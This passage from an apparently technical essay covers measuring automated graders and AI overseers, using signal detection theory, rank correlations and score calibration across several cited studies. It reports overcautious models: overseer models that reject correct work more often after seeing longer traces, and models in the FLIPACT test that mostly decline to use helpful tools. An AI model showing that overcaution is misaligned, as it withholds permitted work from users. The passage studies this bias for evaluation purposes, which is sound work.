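Chen and colleagues conclude that the whole drop in accuracy comes from the threshold. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated that explanation and reduced false alarms, but longer traces still led the three susceptible overseers to reject more correct work. The trace had little effect on the two Claude Opus models, whether or not the reviews were labelled.

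False alarms clearly rose, but the evidence that d′ stayed the same is weaker than the table suggests. When shown no trace, the overseers missed four of about 285 flawed recommendations (1.4%). With the most elaborate trace they missed none, so the d′ for that condition depends on the correction for perfect rates. Pooling the models also hides a large difference between them. For qwen3-next-80b, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% and c fell from −1.29 to −2.05. Those figures imply that its d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7, although Chen and colleagues write that d′ did not collapse.

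Even that fall is uncertain, because the model rejected all of the flawed recommendations in both conditions. Its true hit rate, and therefore its d′, could be higher than the correction assumes. More judgments of the same kind would reduce this uncertainty only slowly. Flawed recommendations that are harder to spot would help more, because the hit rate could then fall below 100%. Chen and colleagues propose such a test with concealed errors. The overseer's stated confidence would not have been a good substitute, since qwen3-next-80b reported an average of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

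### Putting thresholds on a common scale

The criterion c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two classes, and that midpoint depends on the cases in the test. Suppose the original grader, with its threshold at 0.84, grades a new set in which adequate answers are easier to recognise, so that d′ is 2.03. The grader still passes 20% of inadequate answers because its threshold hasn't moved, but c falls from 0.16 to −0.17, which makes the grader look lenient instead of strict.

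Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the evidence in each case. Their test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. The state of the room is a whole number *v*, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by *m*. The evidence in favour of using the tool is

Δ*U* = |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|,

which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room (*v* = −2) and −2 in a dangerously wet one (*v* = 3). "Yes" is correct whenever Δ*U* is above zero. Each tool appears in different states, so a model that knows what a humidifier does must still take the state of the room into account.

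For each of 44 open models, Dong and colleagues fitted the rate of "yes" answers as a logistic curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(Δ*U* − *τ*))).

The slope *a* measures discriminability, and *τ* is the amount of evidence at which the curve crosses 50%. Of the 21 models run without extended reasoning that had a well-determined *τ*, 18 had a positive *τ*, meaning they output "yes" less often than they should have. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had opposite tendencies despite being the same size, with *τ* at +2.18 and −1.10.

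The fitted curve simplifies what the models did. Their "yes" rates jumped between −1 and 0 and were roughly flat on either side, so the models responded to whether a tool helped rather than to how much. For 9 of the 21 models, the rate never reached 50%, so *τ* is an extrapolation. *τ* also closely tracks c/d′, so it can move towards zero when discriminability improves but c stays the same. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign of *τ* and the order of the models.

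Some of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The researchers checked this by asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the preference accounted for most of the positive *τ*. Thresholds also didn't carry over well between tests. Across 18 models, *τ* barely correlated with *c* on When2Call, a benchmark of when to use a software tool.

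Dong and colleagues then tried to change the two quantities separately. They made four models readier to act by adding a vector to their internal activations, and trained an unsteered copy of each model to imitate the steered one. In Qwen3-8B, *τ* fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while *a* did not change significantly (0.47 to 0.55) and accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%. When they instead trained the original model on correct answers, *a* rose to 1.09, *τ* moved to −0.02 and accuracy reached 78%.

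These experiments support the distinction between threshold and discriminability more strongly for some models than for others. For two of the four imitating models, an equivalence test limited the change in *a* to ±0.12. For Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, the data were too imprecise to show whether the change stayed within that range. FLIPACT is very different from dangerous-capability testing, but an evaluator could examine a grader similarly by writing answers with a known number of correct steps and plotting the pass rate against that number.

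### If one class varies more than the other

The formulas for d′ and c assume that scores for adequate and inadequate answers have the same spread. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone changes d′. Let *s* be the standard deviation for inadequate answers divided by that for adequate ones. As the threshold moves, z(*H*) plotted against z(*F*) forms a straight line with slope *s*, and the formulas for d′ and c are correct only if *s* = 1.

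Suppose *s* is 0.6 and the grader starts at the original rates, passing 70% of adequate answers and 20% of inadequate ones. Its scores stay the same, and only its threshold changes. If it raises the threshold until it passes only 5% of inadequate answers, it passes 52% of adequate ones, and d′ appears to rise from 1.37 to 1.69. If it lowers the threshold until it passes half of the inadequate answers, it passes 85% of adequate ones, and d′ appears to fall to 1.03.

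A measure that allows for unequal spread is

d_a = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [z(*H*) − *s* × z(*F*)],

which stays at 1.25 for all three thresholds. But it would change the verdict on history A. A pure threshold shift to a false-alarm rate of 35% would give a hit rate of 79%, not 84%, and d_a rises from 1.25 to 1.49. What looked like greater leniency would then be partly an improvement in discriminability.

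Cacioli found slopes this low in the three small models of the temperature study, using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the score. The slopes were below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, and mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. (Cacioli's formula for d_a has *s* in front of z(*H*), which fits the inverse ratio.) These slopes describe how confident the models were in their own answers, so they can't be used for a grader of virology answers. The evaluator needs graded scores from that grader, because one set of pass/fail marks gives only one point on the line. Marks from before and after a change give two points, but drawing one line through them assumes that the ranking stayed the same, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

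### If the reference labels are wrong

Errors in the reference labels can lower d′ even when the grader's decisions stay the same. Suppose the experts in the original example had wrongly labelled 30% of the adequate answers as inadequate, regardless of how the grader marked them. The grader would pass 196 of the 280 answers labelled adequate, which is still 70%. But the 720 answers labelled inadequate would include 120 adequate ones, and the grader would pass 204 of the 720. The measured false-alarm rate would be 28% instead of 20%, and d′ would drop from 1.37 to 1.10.

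The 30% figure is realistic for automatic scoring. When Cacioli had a sample of 1,200 automatic scores checked by hand, the program had rejected 30.1% of the correct answers and accepted only 1.3% of the wrong ones. It rejected correct answers mostly because its list of accepted answers was incomplete or because the model's answer was wordy. Cacioli argues that comparisons between temperatures remain valid because the same questions produce the same wordy answers each time. An evaluator who compares two different models can't assume this, because the newer model may write longer answers and the program may reject more of its correct ones.

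Label errors can also raise the estimated d′. If the reference labels come from a model that makes the same mistakes as the grader, the labels and the grader will agree on those mistakes, and the grader will seem to discriminate better than it does.

### Whether d′ stays fixed when only the bias changes

If d′ and c measure separate things, an intervention that affects only the readiness to say "yes" should not change d′. *Represented but misread* reports a direct test of this, in which language models judged whether a human or an AI had written German texts. The models were told either that 20% of the texts came from an AI or that 80% did. This information should change how readily a model answers "AI" but not how well it distinguishes the texts.

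The study included 72 comparisons across models, training stages, sets of texts and orders of the answer options. On average, c moved by 1.19 and d′ by 0.14, without a consistent direction. But the 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 comparisons, where chance would produce about four. In 24 comparisons, c couldn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had this problem, c moved reliably every time and d′ three times, by 0.10 on average.

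So d′ is only roughly stable when bias changes. A change of 0.1 or 0.15 is weak evidence that the decision rule has changed, even if it is statistically significant. History B's gain of 0.66 is much larger than these shifts. The study averaged d′ over both orders of the answer options and compared training stages only on identical prompts, which removes some of the variation.

Prompts meant to change only the bias can also fail. When Cacioli told two models to be cautious, c hardly moved (by 0.01 to 0.11), while discriminability fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Changing the temperature caused a different problem because it altered the answers. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, accuracy on one question set fell from 59% to 34% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, yet its d_a rose from 1.03 to 1.57. The d_a rose because the confidence scores of right and wrong answers moved further apart, not because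 the model knew more.

### Equal d′, different passes

The main limit of the method is that two graders with equal d′ may use different decision rules. Hit and false-alarm rates are computed from the totals for each class, so they don't show which answers passed. Suppose an updated grader again passes 280 adequate and 120 inadequate answers, leaving d′ and c unchanged. As few as 160 of the adequate answers it passes (280 + 280 − 400) could be ones that passed before, and the inadequate passes need not overlap at all. Up to 480 of the 1,000 marks could therefore have changed. One grader might reward a correct diagnosis and the other a complete protocol, yet both could identify adequate answers equally well.

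A change in d′ is more informative, but it isn't proof of a new rule either. Random noise lowers d′ without favouring any type of answer. Adding independent random error as large as the existing spread within each class would lower a grader's d′ from 1.37 to 0.97, and averaging repeated scores would recover part of the loss. d′ also depends on the cases being graded. In *Represented but misread*, a simple classifier had learned to recognise AI-written newspaper articles from the internal activations of Gemma models. Applied unchanged to chat messages, it had a median d′ of −0.46. It tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI ones because features that marked AI writing in the newspaper articles marked human writing in the chats.

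A change in the sign of d′ can be stronger evidence, depending on how the evaluator calculates it. When the two classes differ in spread, an extreme threshold alone can make z(*H*) − z(*F*) negative. In the example with *s* at 0.6, this happens once about 99.5% of inadequate answers pass. *Represented but misread* calculates d′ from the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the cases, so moving the threshold cannot change it. If this d′ changes sign on the same cases by more than sampling error and reruns can explain, the rule must have changed. On identical prompts, Gemma 3 4B's d′ for the newspaper texts fell from +0.48 before post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant) to −0.34 after it. That result is fragile because the 103 text segments came from only 14 articles, but d′ fell by an average of 0.34 across the six model families in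 the study (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

When d′ stays the same, the evaluator can split the table of flips into adequate and inadequate answers. In history A, if the number of old passes that now fail is well above the retest floor, that would suggest the grader is using a different rule, even though it separates adequate from inadequate answers as well as before.

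## Ranking and calibration tests on graded scores

Pass/fail marks show which answers crossed the threshold, but not how far any of them moved. If the old and new graders also give each answer a graded score, an evaluator can check for a rule change more directly. The ranking test checks whether they rank the answers in the same order. If they do, the calibration test fits one increasing map between the two sets of scores on some of the answers, then checks whether it removes the difference on the others. If only the threshold changed, neither test should find differences larger than noise.

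Suppose an old grader, A, gives ten responses the scores 1 to 10, and a response passes at 7 or more. Two possible replacements, B and C, use a scale that runs up to 12:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Grader B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Grader C | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 11 |

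A passes four responses. B and C each pass six, and both have a mean score of 7.5, two points above A's. Raising the pass threshold to 9 for B leaves the same four passes as A. The same threshold for C also leaves four, but only three match A's, and the other is response 3, which A scored near the bottom.

### Measuring whether the order survived

Kendall's τ compares the responses two at a time. (It has nothing to do with the τ that Dong and colleagues used for a threshold.) If the two graders order *P* pairs the same way and *Q* pairs in opposite ways, then for *n* responses without ties

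τ = (*P* − *Q*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Ten responses make 45 pairs. A and B agree on all 45, so τ is 1. A and C agree on 32 and disagree on 13, so τ is (32 − 13)/45, or 0.42. A τ of 0 means the graders agree on half of the pairs, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

Spearman's ρ uses the distance each response moves in the ranking. If response *i* moves *dᵢ* places, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

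For C, the squared distances add up to 74 and ρ is 0.55. Squaring gives larger changes in rank more weight, so Response 1, which rises five places, contributes 25 of the 74.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also measures ranking, but against a reference that divides the responses into two classes. If A's verdicts are the reference, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of an old pass and an old fail. C scores the old pass higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24 = 0.875. (A tie would count as half.) The AUC ignores the order within each class. A grader that reversed the order of A's four passes and of its six fails, but kept every pass above every fail, would have an AUC of 1. τ is therefore the better check on the whole decision rule, while the AUC shows whether the new scores still separate the old passes from the old fails.

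All three measures depend only on which response in a pair scores higher, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as adding 2 or doubling, does not change the measures.

Ties make τ hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many pairs are tied. If a grader gives response 10 a score of 8 and every other response a 7, it agrees with A on the 9 pairs it orders and leaves 36 tied. Dividing the 9 agreements by all 45 pairs gives 0.2, while leaving out the ties gives 1. The common variant τ_b divides by √(45 × 9), where 45 and 9 are the numbers of pairs ordered by A and the other grader, and gives 0.45.

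Leaving out ties can make a grader look more accurate than it is. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 configurations of automated graders with 4,501 ratings that workers had given to AI responses to workplace tasks. One configuration, based on Llama-3.3-70B, gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs that the workers had rated differently, and tied the rest. It ordered 63% of the pairs it didn't tie correctly. When ties count as half correct, its accuracy falls to 50.7%, barely better than chance, while the median for all 33 configurations is about 63%.

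### How much reordering is normal

A grader that scores the same responses twice will usually order some pairs differently, so a τ below 1 doesn't establish a rule change. The retest floor for this test is the τ between two runs of the same grader. When Zhang and Yang had automated graders score research proposals twice, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for most graders and only 0.34 for one. A τ of 0.42 between old and new scores on a large set of responses would be strong evidence of a different order if the floor were 0.82, but no evidence if it were 0.34. The evaluator should rerun both graders, because a new grader that applies the same rule with more noise will also lower τ.

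The usual significance test for τ checks only whether the old and new graders' orders are related. With ten responses, a random order reaches a τ of 0.42 or more about 5% of the time. A significant result therefore shows that the graders have something in common, but it doesn't show whether the grading rule changed. To test for a rule change, the evaluator can resample the responses many times, calculate the old–new τ and the retest τ each time, and count how often the old–new τ is lower.

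The result can also depend on whether the evaluator compares answers within each question or across all questions. A new grader might rank the answers to each question in the same order as the old one but score one question more harshly and another more leniently. Lyu and Thompson found more than 7,000 cases that comparing answers only within tasks would miss. In each case, a grader ranked the answers within each of two tasks in the same order as the workers, but gave the higher average score to the task the workers had scored lower on average.

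Lyu and Thompson first showed one fine-tuned grader a single response at a time, then gave it examples and all the responses to a task together. With this change, the rank correlation with workers' ratings of single responses rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but the correlation with their average ratings of tasks fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Both changes reappeared on a separate set of tasks and workers, although the workers' averages were unreliable.

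### Graders that give only a verdict

Pass/fail marks are scores with only two values, so many pairs of answers are tied. The AUC of the marks is (*H* + 1 − *F*)/2, the average of the hit rate and the share of inadequate answers that fail, so it depends on the threshold. The original virology grader in the previous section, with *H* = 70% and *F* = 20%, has an AUC of 0.75 on its marks. Under the normal model, the scores behind those marks would have an AUC of 0.83. If a stricter threshold passed only 5% of inadequate answers and 39% of adequate ones, the AUC of the marks would fall to 0.67, even though the scores would still rank the answers in the same order.

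The loss can be larger in practice. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares language models' yes/no verdicts on mathematical reasoning with the probability the models assigned to "yes". On a set of school-level problems, the AUC rose from 0.703 with the verdicts to 0.848 with the probabilities for Gemma 3, and from 0.582 to 0.873 for Qwen2.5.

Many commercial graders don't reveal such probabilities, but the evaluator can still obtain a curve by asking the grader for scores and applying the cut to them, as Chen and colleagues recommend in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The evaluator moves the cut across the whole scale and calculates two rates at each step, such as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues plot invariance against sensitivity and call the result a validity frontier.

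A sweep of the cut on Grader C's scores shows that no cut passes all four of A's passes without also passing some of A's fails. A cut of 10 passes three of A's passes and none of its fails. Lowering the cut to 9, then 8, then 7 adds one of A's fails each time. A's fourth pass is added only at 6, by which point three of A's fails also pass.

Chen and colleagues used such sweeps to compare seven graders that judged whether claims went beyond their evidence. At cuts where the graders kept their verdict after at least 90% of harmless edits, average invariance was 0.945. Average sensitivity was only 0.319, meaning the graders changed their verdict after fewer than a third of the edits that altered what a claim asserted.

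The scoring scale affects the measurement. A grader that uses only three of ten possible scores produces a curve with few points, and one that gives no scores still produces a single point. Chen and colleagues rightly don't vary the prompt to get more points, because a new prompt can change the ranking as well as the threshold. Asking for a score could also lead a grader to weigh the evidence differently than it would for a verdict. The evaluator can check this by collecting both scores and ordinary verdicts, then testing whether any score cutoff reproduces the verdicts.

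If the grader must give pass/fail verdicts, the evaluator can ask for each verdict several times and use the share of passes as the score. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends this when the grader reasons before answering. A probability taken after one line of reasoning depends on that reasoning, and the grader might reason differently on another attempt.

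### The same order with different pass rates

A ranking test cannot detect how harsh or lenient a grader is. Grader B has a τ of 1, but it would raise the pass rate from 40% to 60% if the pass threshold stayed the same.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how harshly each of 12 automated graders scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient grader averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. The graders' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who chose a grader by correlation would have missed almost all of this 219-point spread.

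Lyu and Thompson found still larger differences in pass rates. Workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable (at least 7 on a nine-point scale), while the automated graders' rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned grader ordered 59.5% and 59.6% of pairs correctly, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. A grader with a small average error could also have an inaccurate pass rate. One configuration of GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.12 points above the workers but accepted 78.4% of the responses, because so many of its scores were close to the cutoff of 7.

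The title *Right Order, Wrong Scale* overstates how accurate the ordering was. The best of the near-complete configurations ordered 65.8% of the pairs correctly. A simple statistical model that used only the words in each response, trained on 36,649 of the workers' ratings, reached 64.3%. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement may come from the workers.

### Fitting a map between the scales

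The calibration test starts with an anchor set, a fixed set of responses that both graders have scored. The evaluator fits a map on part of it and tests the map on the rest. The map can run in either direction, but converting new scores to the old scale lets the evaluator keep the old cut. Several kinds of map are common:

- **A moved cut** corresponds to adding or subtracting a constant. It works if the new grader is equally harsher or more lenient throughout the scale.
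- **A linear map**, *a* × score + *b* with *a* above zero, can also correct a grader that spreads its scores more or less widely.
- **Logistic scaling**, also called Platt scaling, converts the new score *s* into the probability that the old grader would have passed the response, 1/(1 + exp(−(*as* + *b*))).
- **Isotonic regression** allows any shape that never goes down, and picks the one with the smallest squared error.

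With Platt scaling, passing every response whose probability exceeds 50% is the same as moving the cut to −*b*/*a*. To estimate a pass rate, the evaluator should average the probabilities instead. Isotonic regression can give neighbouring scores the same probability, but it never reverses the order of two scores.

For grader B, subtracting 2 leaves no error. Grader C is different. The table shows the results of fitting three maps to all ten of its scores, with a guess of A's mean score for every response as a baseline. The error is the square root of the mean squared difference from A's scores. For the last column, each response was left out in turn and predicted from a map fitted to the other nine:

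| Map from C to A | Mean | Passes at 7 | Error on the fitted responses | Error on left-out responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Straight line | 5.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Isotonic regression | 5.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Guess the mean | 5.5 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

All three maps match A's mean exactly, but so does the baseline, which doesn't use C's scores. The isotonic map looks much better than the others on the responses used to fit it, but much of that advantage disappears on left-out responses. The isotonic map gives five responses the same score of 4.6, including response 1, which A scored 1, and response 8, which A scored 8.

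An evaluator needs a retest floor for these errors too, because two runs of grader A would also differ. A line fitted from one noisy run to the other would have a slope below 1 even though nothing had changed. The evaluator can fit the same kind of map between two runs of the old grader and compare its left-out error with the error for the new grader. A clearly larger error for the new grader could come from a rule change, extra noise in the new grader, or a curved relationship that the chosen map was too rigid to fit. If τ is at its retest floor, a rule change is less likely.

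*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows how to compare maps fairly. It uses 62,621 automated scores for AI responses and summaries that people had also rated on a five-point scale. For each combination of dataset, criterion and grader, it tests every map on the same held-out 30% of the data. Most of the methods brought the scores significantly closer to the human ratings, but the median rank correlations with those ratings stayed at 0.494 for ρ and 0.450 for τ_b. Increasing maps can't change these correlations because they keep the scores in the same order.

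Their preferred method was quantile matching, which replaces each new score with the old-scale score at the same percentile. For example, a score higher than 80% of the new scores becomes the score higher than 80% of the old ones. This makes the two distributions as similar as possible, so it almost guarantees the old pass rate, whether or not the same answers pass. For grader C, quantile matching is the same as subtracting 2. It gives four passes, but one of them is still wrong. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, a median of only 55% of scores exactly matched the human rating after quantile matching.

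Calibrating the mean can leave the acceptance rate wrong. Lyu and Thompson used isotonic regression to bring the mean of every near-complete configuration within 0.003 points of the workers' mean. When they applied the cut of 7 to the calibrated scores, the acceptance rates were still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. A map that predicts average ratings pulls the scores of uncertain responses towards the middle of the scale, so too few of them clear a cut near the top. Calibrating the probability of acceptance instead reduced the error to at most 0.1 percentage points. But assigning every response the same probability did about as well, so matching the overall rate is not evidence that a grader can identify which responses are acceptable.

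Sunkavalli's essays show what this means for individual verdicts. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper graders wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, if the human scores are taken as correct. After a constant correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The two kinds of error had become much more balanced, which helps the pass rate, but 26% of the essays still had the wrong verdict. (Sunkavalli added these calibration tests after registering the study plan, so they are exploratory.)

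### Looking for patterns in the remaining differences

A small average error can hide errors that cancel out. If a new virology grader scores protocols a point too low and diagnoses a point too high, the overall average may show no difference. The evaluator should therefore compare the calibrated new scores with the old ones separately for each topic, answer length, tested model and part of the scale.

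A single shift can't explain a difference between graders that changes sign from one group to another. Zhang and Yang found such a pattern between two versions of Gemma. The new version was 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, but it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the research proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. They interpret this as a change in how the proposals are ranked. The sign change alone doesn't prove that, because a grader that merely spread its scores more widely would also rate weak work lower and strong work higher. But a linear map can correct for spread, and the one they fitted to all of the main proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in the differences between the two versions.

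Grouping cases by one of the scores being compared can create a false pattern. If human raters make random errors, the essays they score lowest will include some they marked too low, and any independent grader will tend to score those essays higher. The reverse happens with the essays they score highest. Sunkavalli's graders seemed to show this pattern, averaging 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth.

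To find out how much of this was real, Sunkavalli turned to English essays that two trained people had scored separately. The first person's scores determined the groups, and the second person's served as the comparison, so the errors used to form the groups could not affect the differences. Automated graders still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets. On one set the pattern disappeared, and on another it reversed. (Zhang and Yang grouped proposals by human reviewers' scores and compared two automated graders, so their result doesn't have this problem.)

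Maia Polo and colleagues offer a formal way to test for such patterns. Their model assumes that human and automated graders share an underlying score, but that other features can affect the automated one:

*Z*_auto = *βZ*_human + *γ*₁*X*₁ + *γ*₂*X*₂ + …

The *X* values are features of the answer, such as its length or tone. Each grader has its own cutoffs for turning *Z* into a rating. An evaluator could use the old grader in place of the humans. If every *γ* is zero and *β* is positive, different cutoffs and a different slope explain the whole change, and the underlying scores stay in the same order. If the *γ* for length isn't zero, two answers that the old grader rated equally can get different scores from the new one because one is longer.

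The method estimates each *γ* with a standard error, so the evaluator can test each feature separately. Testing dozens of features will produce false positives, which the evaluator should correct for, and Maia Polo and colleagues name a procedure for this. The test covers only the features the evaluator included, so a new grader could depend on an unmeasured feature even if every listed *γ* is zero.

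### When the anchor set misleads

Suppose the evaluator had used only responses 2, 4, 6 and 8 to compare A with C. These responses are evenly spread over most of the old scale, and C gave them 3, 4, 5 and 6. For these four, τ is 1, and the line A = 2 × (C − 2) fits perfectly. The evaluator would conclude that C had compressed the scale and would move the cut from 7 to 5.5. Seven of the ten responses would then pass, including response 1. Responses 1, 3, 5 and 6 would have given a τ of −0.67.

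A larger set of anchors can still cover too narrow a range of scores. Zhang and Yang fitted a linear map for Gemma on 24 anchors, but the old version had scored them all within two points of each other. The fitted slope was 2.5, and the map greatly increased the average error on other proposals. A narrow range also lowers τ, because small random errors are enough to reorder answers of similar quality. Anchors that are all either excellent or terrible raise τ, because almost any competent grader will put them in the right order, however it treats the borderline answers on which the pass rate depends.

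The number of anchors an evaluator needs depends on the calibration map. In Sunkavalli's results, the average error on essays outside the anchor set was 191 points without calibration. A constant correction reduced it to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. With 100 anchors, a linear map reduced it to 154, but the more flexible equipercentile method, a form of quantile matching, overfitted and reduced it only to 178. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also reports that isotonic regression overfits when the scores take only a few values, and finds Platt scaling the more reliable default.

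More anchors help less when the scoring standard varies from item to item. Subasic and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset that gives every task its own rubric. They recommend a separate map for each criterion. In capability tests where every question has its own rubric, a shared map may average over real differences between questions, but a separate map for each question needs many more expert scores.

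Expert scores are scarce in specialised fields, but calibrating automated graders to them is feasible. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 scores from expert panels to calibrate three automated graders of medical diagnoses, with a separate isotonic map for each grader and criterion. The graders had been stricter than the experts, and calibration improved the graders' agreement with one another. Because the maximum score was still 5, raising the lower scores also narrowed the range of scores, leaving less room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

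### Correcting a pass rate without graded scores

If only pass/fail marks are available, the evaluator can't calibrate individual answers, but may still be able to correct the pass rate. The method, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, needs the grader's hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, measured on answers that experts have labelled. If *π* is the true share of adequate answers, the grader's observed pass rate is

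observed rate = *Hπ* + *F*(1 − *π*),

because it passes a share *H* of the adequate answers and a share *F* of the others. Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (observed rate − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

In history A of the virology example, the updated grader had *H* = 0.84, *F* = 0.35 and a pass rate of 54.6%. The correction gives (0.546 − 0.35)/(0.84 − 0.35) = 0.40, the share the experts found adequate. History B, with *H* = 0.93 and *F* = 0.29, also gives 0.40. So the correction can recover the true rate after either kind of change, but it can't show which kind occurred.

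*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same equation in reverse. If a policy requires action when 20% of answers are truly adequate, the evaluator can calculate the pass rate the grader should produce at that threshold. It is 30% for the original grader, with *H* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.20, and about 45% for the grader in history A.

The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in *H* and *F*. Suppose the grader in history A passes 54.6% of 1,000 new answers, but *H* and *F* are estimated from only 40 adequate and 60 inadequate labelled answers. An approximate 95% interval for the true rate runs from 21% to 59%, and most of its width comes from the uncertainty in *F*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the interval also widens quickly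 as *H* and *F* get closer. If *H* is 0.55 and *F* is 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected one.

The correction is especially difficult when passes are rare, which matters for evaluations that try to show a capability is absent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. The automated classifier had wrongly matched 3 of 94 labelled pairs, so the study estimated *F* at 3.2% and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true *F* from about 0.7% to 9%. If a grader with the same record passed 5% of a model's answers, the true rate could be 5% or zero.

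With even fewer labels, the correction can fail completely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labelled cases of the class that determines *F*, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer transactions in which an automated grader reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the observed rate was zero, the formula could only return zero or less.

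*H* and *F* must also apply to the answers being graded. An anchor set can't guarantee this, because its answers never change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that anchors can show that the grader is stable, but not that it marks a new model's answers correctly. Suppose a new model writes more convincing wrong answers, so that the grader from history A passes 45% of them instead of 35%. If 40% of the model's answers are adequate, as before, the observed pass rate will be 60.6%. Correcting this with the old *F* gives 52%, so the model will seem to have improved by 12 percentage points. The evaluator can avoid this error by having experts label a sample of the new model's answers and estimating *H* and *F* again.

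## When the grader changes or graders disagree

An evaluator who uses a language model as a grader will eventually have to replace it, usually while keeping the same prompt and pass mark, because providers release new versions and retire old ones. Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of open models and found that the newer version was more lenient in two of them, although many people expect newer graders to be stricter. They preregistered the study, fixing the prompts and analysis for each stage before collecting its scores. The graders scored research proposals, so the results show how a replacement can go wrong but not how often this happens with graders of dangerous-capability answers.

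The study uses the score model from the first section, *s*(*x*) = *g*(*w*·*z*(*x*) + *b*). A new version can change the offset *b*, the weights *w* or the slope of *g*, and Zhang and Yang call the resulting failures origin, order and resolution. An origin failure is a threshold shift, an order failure is a rule change, and a resolution failure is a resolution loss. If *g* simply reports the total, the old score minus the new one is

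(*w*_old − *w*_new)·*z*(*x*) + (*b*_old − *b*_new).

When the weights have changed, this gap depends on the proposal, so two proposals with the same old score can get different new ones.

### Three replaced graders

Zhang and Yang took 348 proposals from machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed for soundness. They set aside 48 as anchors: 12 without known defects, 12 with serious defects and 24 ordinary proposals. The other 300 formed the pool, which represented the work a grader would do after the switch. The old and new versions of the grader scored the same proposals with the same prompt, and each scored the pool a second time to measure the retest floor. "SD" below means standard deviations of the scores.

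| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean, anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Change in mean, pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Separation of sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| τ between versions, pool | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| τ between two runs, old / new | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.76 |

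Qwen comes closest to a threshold shift. The new version was more lenient on weak (0.23 SD), middling (0.37 SD) and strong (0.41 SD) proposals. But τ between the versions was below both retest values, so some proposals probably changed rank order as well. It is hard to say which ones, because the gaps for individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 between the two passes, so about three quarters of their variation was noise.

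The correction to Qwen's mean also depended on which proposals were used to fit it. A straight-line map fitted to 24 of the anchors overcorrected, leaving a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction. Maps fitted to 40 proposals drawn at random from the pool typically removed 76% of the gap. The anchors included far more proposals that were clearly sound or clearly flawed than a random sample would, which helps detect a failure but isn't ideal for fitting a correction.

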